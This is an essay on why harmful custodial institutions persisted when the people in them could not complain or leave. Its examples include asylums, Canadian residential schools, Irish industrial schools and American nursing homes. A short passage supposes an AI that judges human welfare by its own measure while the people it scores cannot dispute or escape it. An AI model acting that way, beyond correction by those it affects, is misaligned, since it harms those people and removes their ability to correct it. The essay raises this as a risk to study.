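# Why harmful custodial institutions persisted without feedback from the people in their care, and what this implies for an AI that measures human welfare itself

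## What were these institutions, and what feedback did they lack?

A custodial institution houses and feeds people, controls their daily lives, and does not let them leave freely. From the early nineteenth century to the late twentieth, governments, churches and charities in Europe and North America built many of these institutions for people with mental illness, orphans and the children of the poor, Indigenous children, and people with disabilities. Many of the founders meant to do good, as they understood it, but many of their institutions did serious harm for generations. The people in care, called patients, pupils or residents, rarely had a part in judging the results. That fell to their benefactors, meaning the officials, clergy, doctors and donors who founded, funded, ran or supervised an institution in their name.

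### Asylums, residential schools and institutions for disabled people

In the first half of the nineteenth century, reformers persuaded American states and English counties to build public asylums for people whom families, jails and workhouses had held until then. In 1845 Parliament required English and Welsh counties to build them. A doctor usually ran the asylum, and he promised to cure patients through regular hours, quiet, work and decent treatment. Superintendents supported this promise with recovery rates they calculated themselves. The asylums kept filling, and by the mid-1950s American public mental hospitals held more than half a million people. The sociologist Erving Goffman did a year of field work at one of the largest, St. Elizabeths, a federal hospital in Washington, and gave its population as over 7,000 in the preface to *Asylums* (1961).

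Residential schools took children away from their families to educate them, and often to remake them. Canada has the fullest official record, because a legal settlement with former pupils set up a commission to compile one. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada's *What We Have Learned* (2015), the settlement covered 139 schools and residences, and the federal government put the number of First Nations, Métis and Inuit pupils at 150,000 or more. The Mohawk Institute, a mission school in what is now Ontario, took its first boarders in 1834. The federal government opened its first industrial school at Battleford in 1883, and the last federally supported residences closed in the late 1990s. The government funded the schools, usually with a grant for each pupil, and Catholic and Protestant churches ran them day to day. Officials and missionaries spoke of farming, trades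 and salvation, but the commission found that politicians also wanted a cheap way out of long-term commitments to Indigenous people, and that the churches wanted state money for their missions. It called the policy behind the schools "cultural genocide".

The Canadian planners drew on the British reformatories and industrial schools for the children of the urban poor, which held over 17,000 children by 1882. They also drew on the boarding school for Native Americans that the United States government opened in 1879 in a disused army barracks at Carlisle, Pennsylvania. In the 2020s, the US Department of the Interior counted more than 400 federally supported boarding schools for Native Americans that had operated between 1819 and 1969. Ireland adopted the British industrial school model through an 1868 law, and had about fifty such schools by the middle of the twentieth century. Irish courts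 committed the children, Catholic religious orders ran most of the schools, and the state paid the schools for each child. Their stated purpose was to save destitute and neglected children from crime and begging.

Institutions for disabled people, especially those with intellectual disabilities, also began as schools. From the middle of the nineteenth century, American states funded "training schools" whose first directors set out to teach children others had called unteachable and then send them home. Within a few decades, most of these schools kept people for life, with the stated aim of protecting the residents or protecting society from them. In the late 1960s, public institutions in the United States held nearly 200,000 people with intellectual disabilities. Willowbrook, which New York State ran on Staten Island, housed over 6,000 of them in buildings meant for about 4,000.

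### What the three had in common

In *Asylums*, Goffman defined a total institution as a place where many people in the same situation live and work, "cut off from the wider society for an appreciable period of time", under a formal administration. Most people in a modern society sleep, work and play in different places, with different companions and under different authorities. In a total institution, people do all of these in one place under one authority. They do everything alongside a large group of others, whom the staff treat alike. Officials impose the timetable and justify the whole arrangement by a single plan that is supposed to serve the institution's official aims.

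He sorted such places into five rough groups. Homes for the blind and the orphaned were for people whom others thought incapable and harmless. Mental hospitals were for people thought incapable and unintentionally dangerous. Boarding schools were grouped with army barracks and ships, as places that exist to get some task done. Prisons and monasteries belonged to the other two groups. In all of them he found a split between a small staff, who commonly work an eight-hour day and then go home, and a large managed group with little contact beyond the walls. Each side tends to see the other through hostile stereotypes.

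Goffman focused mostly on how total institutions affect a person's sense of self, but they also remove a source of information about how people are treated. If a child at a day school is bruised there, the parents can see it, and if the child comes to school hungry, a teacher can notice. Separate spheres of life check one another without anyone planning it, and a total institution removes this check by combining them. A principal or ward doctor who wants to know how people are faring then has to rely on his own staff or ask the people themselves.

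The concept of a total institution needs some care. Jones and Fowles, in *Total institutions*, remarked that Goffman defined the term more carefully than many of his imitators have, and he did say that every institution takes up something of its members' world. Gambino, in *Erving Goffman's Asylums and Institutional Culture in the Mid-twentieth-century United States*, found that life at St. Elizabeths, the hospital Goffman studied, was much richer at the time than he described, with group therapy, psychodrama and art therapy. Strict regimentation can also go together with a say in how the place runs. Sundberg (2020), in *The politics of monastic life*, interviewed 20 nuns and 15 monks from Trappist houses in France, who had vowed to obey a superior and to stay in one community until death. They voted on who joined and who led, and they discussed the community's affairs, though a superior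 could keep control of practical matters by not consulting them. A monk or nun who could not bear one house could move to another in the same order. Sundberg distinguishes voluntary from involuntary total institutions, and the three kinds described above were overwhelmingly involuntary.

### Exit and voice

In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when a firm, a public service or a state begins to serve them badly. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain, petition and protest to change things from within, which he called voice. Exit is normally easy for the individual, but voice takes time and effort, and everyone has a reason to hope that somebody else will do it.

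Managers can learn much more from complaints than from customers leaving. Hirschman (1980), in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, an essay that shares its title with the book, contrasted the rich detail of a complaint with "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". A manager who sees customers leave knows that something is wrong but has to guess what. Sometimes he doesn't even know that something is wrong, because dissatisfied customers move among several equally bad suppliers and each supplier gains as many as it loses.

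Departure can also suit the people in charge. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, a commentary on Hirschman's theory, argues that voice denies an organisation the easy option of getting rid of its most demanding customers. Hirschman's own example in 1970 was the Nigerian railway, whose service stayed poor despite competition from lorries. The shippers who minded most switched to the lorries, so the railway lost the customers who would have complained. Hirschman also observed, according to strategy+business' *Exit strategies*, that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their critics to go into voluntary exile.

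Custodial institutions suppressed both exit (leaving) and voice (complaining), yet they lasted, and the Canadian system ran for more than a century. On Hirschman's theory, people who cannot leave should complain more, so a locked institution should hear about its faults quickly. He thought organisations that suppress both exit and voice, such as the Mafia, were especially brittle. Custodial institutions may have survived because their income did not depend on satisfying the people in their care. Asylums were funded by taxes, so they did not lose money when patients were dissatisfied, as a firm does when it loses its buyers.

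The schools received a grant per pupil, so they lost money when parents kept children away. Refusal had worked once before. In the early seventeenth century, Catholic missionaries opened a boarding school for Indigenous boys near what is now Québec City. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada recounts that it failed because parents were reluctant to send their sons and the boys ran home. Three hundred years later, parents had far less freedom to refuse. The government had promised schools on the reserves in several treaties but in many cases did not build them, so families who wanted any education for their children had to accept a residential school. From 1920 the government could also compel attendance by law. Parents still kept children home, which officials attributed to indifference. The commission concluded that the parents had correctly seen that the schools were dangerous.

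Hirschman also described services where neither exit nor voice protects users very well, because they cannot judge the quality. His example was day care for small children. Economists usually call for public regulation of such services, or for providers to police themselves. But Hirschman added that the provider may be ignorant too, because society wants something done about a problem before anyone understands it and gives the job to whoever steps forward. The provider then needs to be educated, and he thought voice was of the greatest importance for this. Nineteenth-century asylum medicine fits this description closely, as does the teaching of children with intellectual disabilities.

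### The correction loop

Well-meaning benefactors can still get things wrong, and a five-step loop would let them find out. They choose an aim, staff act on it, and someone measures the result. The people affected then complain or leave if the action has hurt them or the measurement has missed something. Finally, those in charge correct the action or give up the aim. Here, feedback means information from the people affected that reaches those in charge and changes what they do. It can enter only at the fourth step, when people complain or leave, because everything before that comes from the benefactors themselves.

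The feedback loop can fail at the outset if the people in care would reject the institution's aim. Most asylum patients presumably wanted to be well, even if they disputed that they were ill. The Canadian schools, however, had an aim of the kind that would be rejected. Sir John A. Macdonald, the first prime minister, told the House of Commons in 1883 that Indigenous children should be withdrawn as far as possible from their parents' influence. By that standard, a child who lost her language was a success, and her grief over it was at most a drawback. In an institution for disabled people, the aim could change from teaching pupils to keeping them without anyone deciding it, as the pupils grew up and nobody sent them home.

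Institutions can drift from any aim when money is short. The churches thought the grant was too low, and the commission agreed. Children did chores to keep the schools running when they should have been in class. Goffman described state hospitals with so few doctors that patients' minor physical ailments could have taken up all their time. Understaffing does harm faster on a ward for people who cannot feed or wash themselves.

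Measurement may then hide the drift. In the closing essay of *Asylums*, Goffman observed that when a patient went home, mental hospital staff called it improvement and credited the hospital, though the real reason might be a crowded ward or a persistent family. When a patient stayed, they blamed the stubbornness of the disease, so no outcome could count against the treatment. A school could accurately report its enrolment, and a ward its occupied beds, without showing whether a child was frightened.

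The three settings differ most at the fourth step. Goffman compared the psychiatrist with a repairman. A good repairman listens to the owner's account of the trouble and examines the object himself, and he respects the account even if it is clumsy. In the mental hospital the owner and the object are one person, whom somebody else has usually brought in and who is often angry about it. If the psychiatrist takes the patient's complaints at face value, he stops being a doctor and becomes something like a jailer hearing a prisoner's protest. He is therefore under pressure to treat the complaints he hears as symptoms of the illness. Goffman granted that doctors had probably restrained the attendants somewhat, and he blamed the setting more than the people in it.

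The obstacles were cruder in the schools. Margo Wylde arrived at the school in Amos, Québec, speaking no French, and wondered how she would make anyone understand her. Nick Sibbeston, whom officials placed in a school at Fort Providence at the age of five, learned that crying brought teasing and even punishment. Both later testified to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada, which heard more than 6,000 witnesses, most of them survivors of the schools (*Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future*, 2015). The survivors were recalling events from decades earlier, and those who came forward were not a random sample. For most of them, it was also the first time anyone in authority had asked for an account of their schooling.

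A resident of a ward for people with severe intellectual disabilities might be unable to speak. A complaint would then have to come from a relative or an attendant, and a relative who had no other source of care had good reason to keep quiet.

Correction can fail even when a message gets through, because the people who heard it leave. Goffman observed that psychiatrists commonly quit the state hospital as soon as they could afford to, for private hospitals or private practice with willing patients. Hirschman's railway lost its shippers in the same way. The psychiatrists who could leave were the members of the institution whose complaints the administration would have found hardest to dismiss.

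### The thesis and its rival

One explanation for why the harm lasted is that the people it hurt had no means of correcting it. The benefactors may have been sincere, and even attentive, but they were watching their own figures. On this account, a working feedback channel from the people in care would have ended the harm decades earlier.

The main rival explanation is that those in charge knew about the harm and carried on. Peter Bryce, a Canadian government medical officer, reported on deaths in the schools as early as 1907. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada relates that in 1957 Albert Southard, principal of the Gordon's Reserve school in Saskatchewan, ruled out any pupil council because "in so far as the Indian understands the department's policy, he is against it." Southard already knew what his pupils' people thought of the policy. If most of the record looks like this,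 then missing feedback accompanied the harm without causing it, and the causes lie in money, contempt, and a policy that was working as intended.

If information counts as feedback only when it changes what those in charge do, then every lasting harm lacked feedback by definition, and the thesis that these institutions persisted for lack of feedback can't be tested. Testing it requires separating whether information reached those in charge from whether the people who sent it had any power to make them act on it. The simple form of the thesis concerns only whether the information arrived. It predicts that benefactors were surprised when the facts came out and changed course soon afterwards. The rival view is that they had the facts for years and changed only when somebody could force them to, through a court or a budget. A third view combines the two. Officials could know about the harm and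 do nothing because the people in care could neither leave nor make a complaint count, so the lack of feedback was more a lack of power than of knowledge.

People have begun to ask the same question about artificial intelligence. A developer might build a system to act for people's good and succeed in making it care about them, in whatever sense a machine can. The system would still need a way to tell how they are faring. If it relies on its own measure, and the people it scores can neither dispute the score nor withdraw, it is in the same position as the asylum superintendent with his recovery rates, and its good intentions are no more of a safeguard than his were. What the institutions can teach us about such a system depends on why they did harm. If benefactors went wrong because nobody inside could correct them, a caring system could go wrong in the same way. If they knew about the harm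 and did not care enough to stop it, the record is more useful for understanding motives and who can hold a powerful agent accountable.

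## How did the institutions measure their own success?

Nineteenth-century asylums published a recovery rate, the percentage of admitted patients who were discharged as cured. Superintendents printed it in their annual reports, where anyone could compare it with other asylums' rates. NLM's *Biography*, a short life of the psychiatrist Pliny Earle from the US National Library of Medicine, mentions published rates as high as 90 percent. According to McGovern (1971), in *The Early Career of Pliny Earle*, Samuel Woodward used his high rate at the state hospital in Worcester, Massachusetts, to show the benefits of moral treatment, the asylum regime of work and kindness, and other public asylums then adopted it. *Lunatic Asylums*, an 1846 notice in a medical journal, took the figures from two New York asylums as a sign that doctors were gaining control of "this once most formidable disease".

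Earle ran one of those two asylums and was one of the thirteen founders of the superintendents' professional association, so he knew the method from the inside. He attacked it in 1876 and again in the *American Journal of Insanity* in April 1877.

### Ninety-two recoveries from seven people

His best example came from Worcester, and *Practical Medicine*, a digest of journal articles from September 1877, gives the numbers. Seven people accounted for 106 admissions to the hospital, between 11 and 23 each. The hospital discharged these seven as cured 92 times in all, one of them 22 times. The usual method divides 92 by 106, which gives a recovery rate of 87 percent. Yet two of the seven had died in the hospital, and a third was still a patient there with no hope of recovery. Counting people instead, at most four of the seven got well, or 57 percent, and even that assumes that none of those four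 fell ill again after their last discharge.

When recoveries are divided by admissions, a patient who keeps relapsing and recovering can raise the recovery rate. A patient who recovers once and stays well contributes one admission and one recovery. A patient who is admitted 23 times and goes home cured after all but the last contributes 22 recoveries, a rate of 96 percent. Add a second patient who never leaves, and the pair has 22 recoveries from 24 admissions, or 92 percent, though neither is well. At the Friends' Asylum in Pennsylvania, five patients accounted for 52 recoveries, and three of the five died in the asylum. Earle wanted superintendents to count people rather than cases, or at least to stop reporting the same patient as recovered twice in one year.

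Seven people are an extreme case, and double counting alone can't have produced rates of 90 percent. Superintendents could also choose which patients to count in the total when they calculated a recovery rate. *The American Medical Almanac, for 1841* gave the recoveries in New England asylums as about half of all patients admitted, but 80 to 90 percent of "recent" cases, those ill for less than a year. It added that different institutions applied the term "recent" differently. The famous rates therefore described a smaller group with better prospects, and each asylum decided who belonged to it. Earle's own report for 1845 shows how much the choice of total can change the rate. Of the 242 patients in his asylum that year, he discharged 125, and 61 of those were cured, which is 49 percent of the patients he discharged but 25 percent of all his patients.

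The superintendent also decided what counted as a recovery. *American Institutions for the Insane*, an 1855 notice of Earle's reviews of asylum reports, quotes a Dr. Benedict of the New York State Lunatic Asylum, who said his proportion of recoveries was smaller than usual because "we have been cautious in pronouncing a case recovered". He reported 112 cures that year against 366 admissions, about 31 percent. A less cautious superintendent would have reported a higher rate for the same patients. A table in the fourth annual report of the State Lunatic Hospital at Worcester sorted patients into "cured or curable" and "not curable". Of 110 patients whose insanity the doctors attributed to drink, 54 were in the first group, and the accompanying text gave the share who recover as about 50 percent. The hospital seems to have counted patients it expected to cure as recoveries.

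Earle blamed the inflated figures chiefly on rivalry among superintendents, which could raise the figures without anyone lying. If one asylum reported a recovery rate of 80 percent and its neighbour 40, the neighbour's superintendent had to explain the difference to his trustees. The easiest ways to raise his rate were to define recovery more loosely or recent cases more narrowly. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem with the statistics that central banks use as targets. The principle now called Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people optimise for it. The recovery rate probably did reflect patients' health to some extent when nobody was competing over it, but it became less informative each year that careers and building funds depended on it.

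Asylums kept competing after Earle's criticism. In 1895 *The Story of the Insane from Year to Year*, a column in the British journal *The Hospital*, complained that asylums often discharged patients as recovered when they had not recovered, to show a high recovery rate.

*Madness in the Laboratory and the Rise of Numbers* (Jaskov, 2025), a study of German psychiatry later in the century, argues that a number can hide the disputed judgements that went into it and so make them hard to contest. A patient might have disputed a doctor's opinion about whether she was cured, but she had no way to dispute a figure of 46 percent.

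### What happened once the number was corrected

McGovern writes that Earle's colleagues met his doubts with anger and disdain, but they later accepted his arithmetic. *On the best Mode of tabulating Recoveries from Insanity in Asylum Reports*, a paper given at a British Medical Association meeting in 1880, credited him with drawing attention to the problem and proposed a better table. In January 1887, *The Curability of Insanity*, a review of Earle's book of the same name, called his method substantially unchallenged but noted that many states still used the old one. In 1894, *The Story of the Insane from Year to Year* still calculated the Dorset asylum's recoveries "in the usual way", as a proportion of admissions.

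Counting persons by whether they ended up well also has a flaw, because it gives the hospital no credit when someone with a recurrent illness spends two good years at home between admissions. Months spent at home might have been a fairer measure than either count, and a patient could have suggested it. McGovern mentions a more serious charge from the twentieth-century critic Sanbourne Bockoven, that Earle himself misused statistics to prove that others had misused them.

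Readers drew opposite conclusions from the corrected figures. According to the 1877 digest, Earle believed that at most ten percent of insane people could be cured, and only with early treatment. A second review of his book, also titled *The Curability of Insanity* and published in March 1887, concluded from his statistics that insanity is curable and that hospitals for curing it save the state money.

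Historians usually treat Earle's finding that cure rates were inflated as part of the start of a long malaise in treatment and public policy in the last decades of the century. *The Glamour of Arabic Numbers* (Goodheart, 2015) calls such interpretations well meant but incomplete and inaccurate. Earle's own data support Goodheart to some extent. In their second five years of operation, the twenty institutions Earle surveyed recorded 6,689 recoveries from 14,516 admissions, or 46.08 percent. In their most recent five years, they recorded 8,354 from 24,383, or 34.26 percent. Both figures count cases, as the superintendents did, so the decline was already in their records before Earle proposed a different way of counting. If anything, double counting should have raised the later rate more, because an older hospital has more former patients who can return, so the true fall may have been steeper.

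The fall in the recovery rate has several possible explanations. Average admissions per hospital rose from about 145 a year to about 244 over the same period, so crowding may have made treatment worse. The hospitals may also have admitted patients with less chance of recovery, or their doctors may have become more careful about using the word "cured". Any of these would lower the recovery rate, so the rate alone can't show which explanation is right. Superintendents favoured the second. Dr. MacDonald of the Dorset asylum attributed his low rate to the unfavourable condition of the patients he had admitted, much as Goffman's hospital staff, sixty years later, blamed the disease whenever a patient failed to improve. Patients who had lived on the same ward for ten years could have said whether it had become more crowded or the attendants rougher, but the method didn't include asking them.

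Earle's honest figures may not have improved anyone's care. The January 1887 reviewer claimed that his method had "in many respects modified the care and provision for the insane" but didn't name any changes. McGovern dates the decline of moral treatment into mere custody to the few years after Earle retired in the mid-1880s, so care got worse even as the figures became more accurate. This doesn't prove that one caused the other, but it counts against the idea that accurate self-measurement is enough to improve care.

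If only about one patient in ten recovered for good, as Dr. Searcy of the Alabama asylum believed in 1895, then even a carefully calculated recovery rate did not measure how the other nine lived. Those patients filled the wards, but for them the annual reports gave only deaths, costs and a committee's opinion. The 1895 entry for the Ipswich asylum is typical. It lists 264 patients in residence, 22 deaths during the year and an average weekly cost of 9 shillings and 4 pence a head, and a committee found the asylum's condition satisfactory.

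Earle himself was judged in the same way. McGovern describes how he improved the facilities and made a profit for Northampton, the Massachusetts state hospital, in the 22 years he ran it from 1864. She says that patients admired him, which may be true, but the tributes she quotes in her opening pages come from trustees, a fellow psychiatrist and a historian of the New York Hospital, not from patients.

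### What the schools counted

Schools for Indigenous or poor children had no equivalent of a cure, so managers reported the number of children and the kinds of work they did. The state usually paid per child, so managers put enrolment and attendance first. The Canadian Department of Indian Affairs printed both figures for each school in its annual reports, along with the grades the pupils had reached and the trades offered, such as carpentry and shoemaking.

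Attendance is some evidence of a school's quality where parents have a choice, because a bad school will lose pupils. Where the law compels attendance, the figure also rises with anything that keeps children in, including locked doors and police, so a full school shows only that the authorities could fill it. Records of pupils' trades were no more informative. A boy listed under farming might have been learning to farm or doing the work of a hired man.

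For donors and politicians, the schools had photographs, which were more persuasive than tables. Richard Henry Pratt, who founded the Carlisle school in Pennsylvania, had a local photographer, John Choate, take portraits of pupils when they arrived and again later. In the best-known pair, a young Navajo man named Tom Torlino appears in 1882 with long hair, earrings and a blanket, and three years later with cropped hair and a suit. The Canadian government printed a similar pair in its Indian Affairs report for 1896, showing a boy named Thomas Moore first with braids and then in a school uniform.

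The recovery rate could be high even when an asylum was failing at its real aim, but these pairs of pictures tracked the schools' aim fairly closely, because the aim was to make the children look and live like white Canadians or Americans. Goodhart's law therefore doesn't explain what went wrong at the schools, and a better measure of assimilation would only have helped them carry out the policy.

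Illness is a better test of the schools' honesty, because managers and officials, like parents, at least professed to want healthy children. Ireland's industrial schools had to send the Department of Education a quarterly medical return, which the school's own medical officer prepared. From April 1939 the Department also employed a medical inspector, Dr. Anna McCabe, so for a time it had two counts of illness among the same children. *Department of Education*, a chapter of the Irish state's 2009 report on child abuse that University College Dublin's Industrial Memories project has republished online, reproduces a circular to school managers dated 28 September 1943. In it, the Department complained that schools frequently reported no sick children, or very few, when the inspector's visit at the end of the same quarter revealed "a much larger number".

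The circular doesn't explain the difference. A medical officer who called now and then might honestly have missed what a trained inspector noticed, and one whose post depended on the school had reason not to look hard. The Department in effect asked the people who had sent in the wrong figures to take more care over them. It reminded managers that they and their medical officer were primarily responsible for the children's health, and that the inspector was there to check that their arrangements worked.

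Another of the schools' own records was much more useful. From 1940 the Department had asked managers to keep a standard form for each child, recording the admission examination, any illnesses and treatment, and height and weight every quarter. Some managers seem to have resisted at first, but by the middle of the decade Dr. McCabe was citing medical records as proof that schools were underfeeding children. A drop in weight from one quarter to the next is harder to explain away than a count of sick children, which depends on what the school's doctor chooses to call sickness. Somebody outside the school also read these entries and knew what they meant.

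That arrangement depended on one person, Dr. McCabe. When she retired in 1965, the Department left her post empty until 1976. Reports from the schools' own medical officers, two a year from 1963, first supplemented the inspections and then replaced them. Twenty years earlier, the Department had written that such reports could not be relied on.

### Falls in American nursing homes

Nobody can now recount the sick children of 1943 or find out how many of Woodward's patients stayed well. American nursing homes allow a much larger check of the same kind, because two institutions record the same event. Many nursing home residents also can't easily leave, though stays are often short and the law protects residents far more than it protected asylum patients.

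The federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for people over 65, requires nursing homes to complete a standard assessment of each resident, which includes any fall and how serious the injury was. Staff fill in the form, not the resident. The agency turns the answers into quality measures and publishes them, with ratings of one to five stars, on a website for families choosing a home. This gives homes a motive to leave out falls. But when a resident breaks a hip and goes to hospital, the hospital has a motive to record the injury because it bills Medicare for the treatment.

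Prachi Sanghavi of the University of Chicago and her colleagues matched the two sets of records for 2011 to 2015. They found 150,828 serious falls in the hospital claims, according to the trade publication McKnight's. The homes had reported 57.5 percent of them, leaving about 64,000 unreported. UChicago Medicine's *Significant underreporting in safety data found on Nursing Home Compare website* adds that homes reported 59 percent of falls among white residents and 46 percent among others.

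Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, examined what homes gained by not reporting falls. They extended the data to 2017 and found that 13,179 homes had reported 60.0 percent of 98,669 serious falls among long-stay residents. They then compared the homes that reported fewer than half of their falls with those that reported more than 80 percent.

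| Averages from Sanghavi and Chen | Homes that reported few falls | Homes that reported most falls |
|---|---|---|
| Share of serious falls reported | 33.0% | 94.3% |
| Hospital stays for serious falls, per 100 residents | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Published fall measure (lower looks safer) | 2.63 | 3.71 |
| Quality rating, based largely on self-reports (out of 5) | 3.69 | 3.52 |
| Inspection rating (out of 5) | 2.69 | 2.84 |
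| Staffing rating (out of 5) | 2.98 | 3.21 |

Residents of the two groups of homes went to hospital after falls at almost the same rate. The homes that reported fewer of their falls looked clearly safer on the published measure and had a slightly better quality rating, although they did worse on the ratings based on outside inspections and payroll records. The differences in star ratings are small, and averages don't show what any single home intended. Sanghavi and Chen also checked the reporting of severe pressure ulcers, and found that states with better reporting of falls tended to have worse reporting of ulcers among long-stay residents. This is evidence against dishonesty as the whole explanation, so carelessness and differences in record-keeping must account for some of the gap.

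The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has since run a similar check. Its report, *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), finds that homes didn't report 18,369 of 42,236 serious falls between July 2022 and June 2023. For-profit homes left out 45 percent, nonprofit homes 39 percent and government-owned homes 33 percent, so a profit motive may add to the problem, but the problem exists without one. The unreported share ranged from 21 percent in South Dakota to 64 percent in Washington, DC. Among long-stay residents it was 27 percent, lower than in the Chicago studies, though the methods differ enough that this may not be an improvement. The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported the falls the auditors found, so families who used the website to pick the safest home were, to some extent, picking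 homes that reported fewer of their falls.

The auditors did not investigate why homes left falls out, and they could not calculate what the published rates should have been, since the official measures also include falls that never led to a hospital stay Medicare paid for. Every fall in the audit had put a resident in hospital, and the home had to file a discharge form when that happened, so somebody on the staff will usually have known about the fall. That knowledge did not reach the form, so a supervisor who relied on the forms could sincerely believe that a home was safe while the people who worked there knew better. Whether "the institution" knew therefore depends on whom one asks, and neither the picture of ignorant benefactors nor that of knowing ones fits very well.

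Medicare's administrators accepted the auditors' recommendations, which the HHS OIG website still lists as open. They had already started exploring whether to add hospital claims to the fall measure after HHS OIG reported in 2023 that home health agencies, which send carers to people's houses, had failed to report 55 percent of their patients' serious falls. Claims data would catch many of the missing falls, but if a resident fell, lay on the floor for an hour and never went to hospital, her fall would be missed unless someone asked her about it.

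## What did inspectors look at, and what did they miss?

A government that did not trust an institution's own figures could send inspectors. Victorian England and Wales inspected asylums, Ireland inspected industrial schools, and England now inspects hospitals, care homes and schools. Inspectors in all of these systems found faults and got some of them corrected, but they also missed serious mistreatment, for several distinct reasons.

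### The Commissioners in Lunacy

Until 1845, local magistrates did most of the inspecting outside London. A typical entry in their visitors' book at Lancaster Moor asylum in the 1830s was a single line such as "All appears in good order", according to *Bureaucracy and Mental Illness* (Mellett, 1981). In 1844 a London board with newly extended powers reported on the whole country, and found 21 counties with no asylum and widespread profiteering in private asylums. Parliament responded the next year by creating the Commissioners in Lunacy, chaired by the reformer Lord Ashley, later Earl of Shaftesbury.

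Six salaried commissioners, three doctors and three lawyers, had to inspect every asylum, as well as the workhouses and jails that held people with mental illness. They also licensed private asylums in London and examined the plans for new county asylums. In their first eighteen months they inspected 409 asylums, travelled 10,776 miles and personally examined 17,749 patients. That is nearly 230 patients a week for six men with many other duties, so most of these examinations must have been short.

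The visits were also irregular. By law they were meant to be annual, but the commissioners went to Prestwich Asylum in Lancashire in March 1875 and did not return until the end of September 1876. They visited the workhouse at Ashton-under-Lyne in 1849 and 1852, and then not for another four years. Shaftesbury did not want more inspectors because he thought a small board worked in harmony and a much larger one could not do its business.

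Much of what the commissioners recorded came from the asylums themselves. Two commissioners who visited Lancaster Moor after it had grown into "a vast pile of buildings" doubted that any superintendent could remember every patient. They cited the case books, as far as they had had time to read them, as some evidence of proper care, but the asylum's own staff kept those books. From the 1860s the commissioners also filled their annual reports with statistics, relying on asylum doctors to compile the figures voluntarily. By 1879 the statistical appendices ran to 303 pages. So part of what the public received from the inspectors was the asylums' own reports, published with official authority.

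In workhouses, the commissioners relied on the master to point out the inmates he considered insane, and spoke to those inmates. Mellett writes that masters often left out people who did useful work in the house but could not earn a living outside.

Inspectors who reached a district by train found it hard to keep their visits a surprise. In 1877 James Wilkes, one of the commissioners, told a parliamentary committee about a private asylum in South Wales. Its superintendent had cheerfully admitted that an attendant saw the commissioners arrive at Neath station, which gave the asylum time to get ready.

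The commissioners did talk to patients. In theory, they interviewed those they thought "suitable" in private and those who complained more in front of others. But in the big public asylums they had little contact with individuals, and they seldom saw patients who were out working on the farm. John Bucknill, who had edited the asylum doctors' journal, pointed out that quiet, nearly recovered patients, who stood to gain most from leaving, were the least likely to ask for an interview.

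The Commissioners in Lunacy understood why patients needed to be able to speak in private, because they had criticised others for neglecting this. Bethlem, the old London charity hospital, was outside their ordinary inspections, and in 1851 they needed an order from the Home Secretary to enter it. In February 1852 they reported on how its governors had supervised it. A committee of governors went through the wards once a month, never at night and mostly when the attendants expected them. The governors looked at cleanliness, ventilation and warmth, and at whether the patients were calm. An attendant always went with them, so patients had no chance to complain privately, and nobody kept a detailed written record of what the governors saw.

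The commissioners found that as many as fifteen women had been sleeping naked in the basement ward. The matron said she had not known, and she never saw these patients after the staff put them to bed. There was also evidence that attendants had laid dirty women naked on a stone floor and washed them with cold water and a mop. The commissioners could not establish how common this was, but they were satisfied that it had happened recently.

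The commissioners' tour of the wards alone would probably not have uncovered this. The matron had walked them through the women's side, much as attendants had escorted the governors. They had come because of complaints about the treatment of one patient, Miss A. M. The staff's answers during the visit made them suspicious, and afterwards they summoned witnesses and demanded documents. Other people volunteered evidence when they heard about the inquiry. The commissioners had neither the time nor the staff to investigate each of the hundreds of places on their list this way.

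When the commissioners found something wrong, they often could not make anyone fix it. They could recommend changes in a workhouse but had no power to enforce them. Magistrates licensed private asylums outside London, and in 1850 the commissioners urged those in Wiltshire not to renew the licence of Belle Vue House in Devizes, which they had repeatedly found defective. The chairman of the magistrates did not answer the letter, and the magistrates renewed the licence two years running. The commissioners were also reluctant to close asylums themselves. Wilkes told Parliament in 1859 that refusing licences would reduce many asylum owners' families to beggary, and that he and his colleagues had "erred upon the side of lenity".

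Even so, the commissioners achieved a good deal. Mellett writes that they had more influence than formal power, passed on what worked in one asylum to the others, and blocked unsuitable building plans. A strongly worded circular in January 1846 got superintendents to keep the case books the law required. He credits the commissioners with securing standard records and a minimum of humane treatment in asylums, but says they could not do this in workhouses. The *Lunacy Act, 1890*, as printed in the Irish Statute Book, required them to visit workhouses on whatever days and at whatever hours they thought fit, which dealt with the problem of timing. They then had to send their written report to the Local Government Board, the central authority for workhouses, which one former commissioner remembered as the greatest obstacle to their work.

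### The Irish checklist

The law required an inspection of every Irish industrial school each year. The Irish state's 2009 inquiry report, known as the Ryan Report, records 389 visits to 50 schools in a table that Industrial Memories reproduces. The average was 0.78 visits per school per year, which implies a period of about ten years. The highest provincial average was 0.93, in Leinster.

In 1950 the Department of Education's inspectors spent only sixteen days inside all the schools in the country, one of them in Dublin. Inspections were also spread unevenly. Baltimore, in County Cork, had three in 1947, while Artane in Dublin, the largest of the schools, had none from 1950 to 1952. The Ryan Report suggests that distance may have been one reason, and no inspector visited an industrial school in Connacht or Ulster in 1949. But distance can't explain the lack of inspections at Artane, which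 was in the same city as the Department.

Inspectors worked partly from a printed checklist with entries for accommodation, equipment, sanitation, health, food, clothing, recreation and fire precautions. It had no entry for corporal punishment or for how staff treated the children from day to day. An inspector could therefore complete it honestly at a school where the Brothers beat boys every day. If the entries were satisfactory, the general remarks might be no longer than "well-run school".

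A separate medical checklist for individual children included nail-biting and stammering, along with teeth, thyroid and eyesight. Both habits have many causes, including fear. A doctor who noticed that half a dormitory bit their nails might have wondered why, but nail-biting was on the checklist as a health item.

Inspection did find problems with food. Diet was on the checklist, and in the mid-1940s Dr. McCabe could use the children's recorded weights to prove that schools were underfeeding them, as the last section described. The Department then wrote to managers to have this corrected, "with mixed success". Where inspectors found something wrong, their remarks could run to several pages, so they were not simply approving whatever they saw. They were fairly good at finding the kinds of fault their instructions covered.

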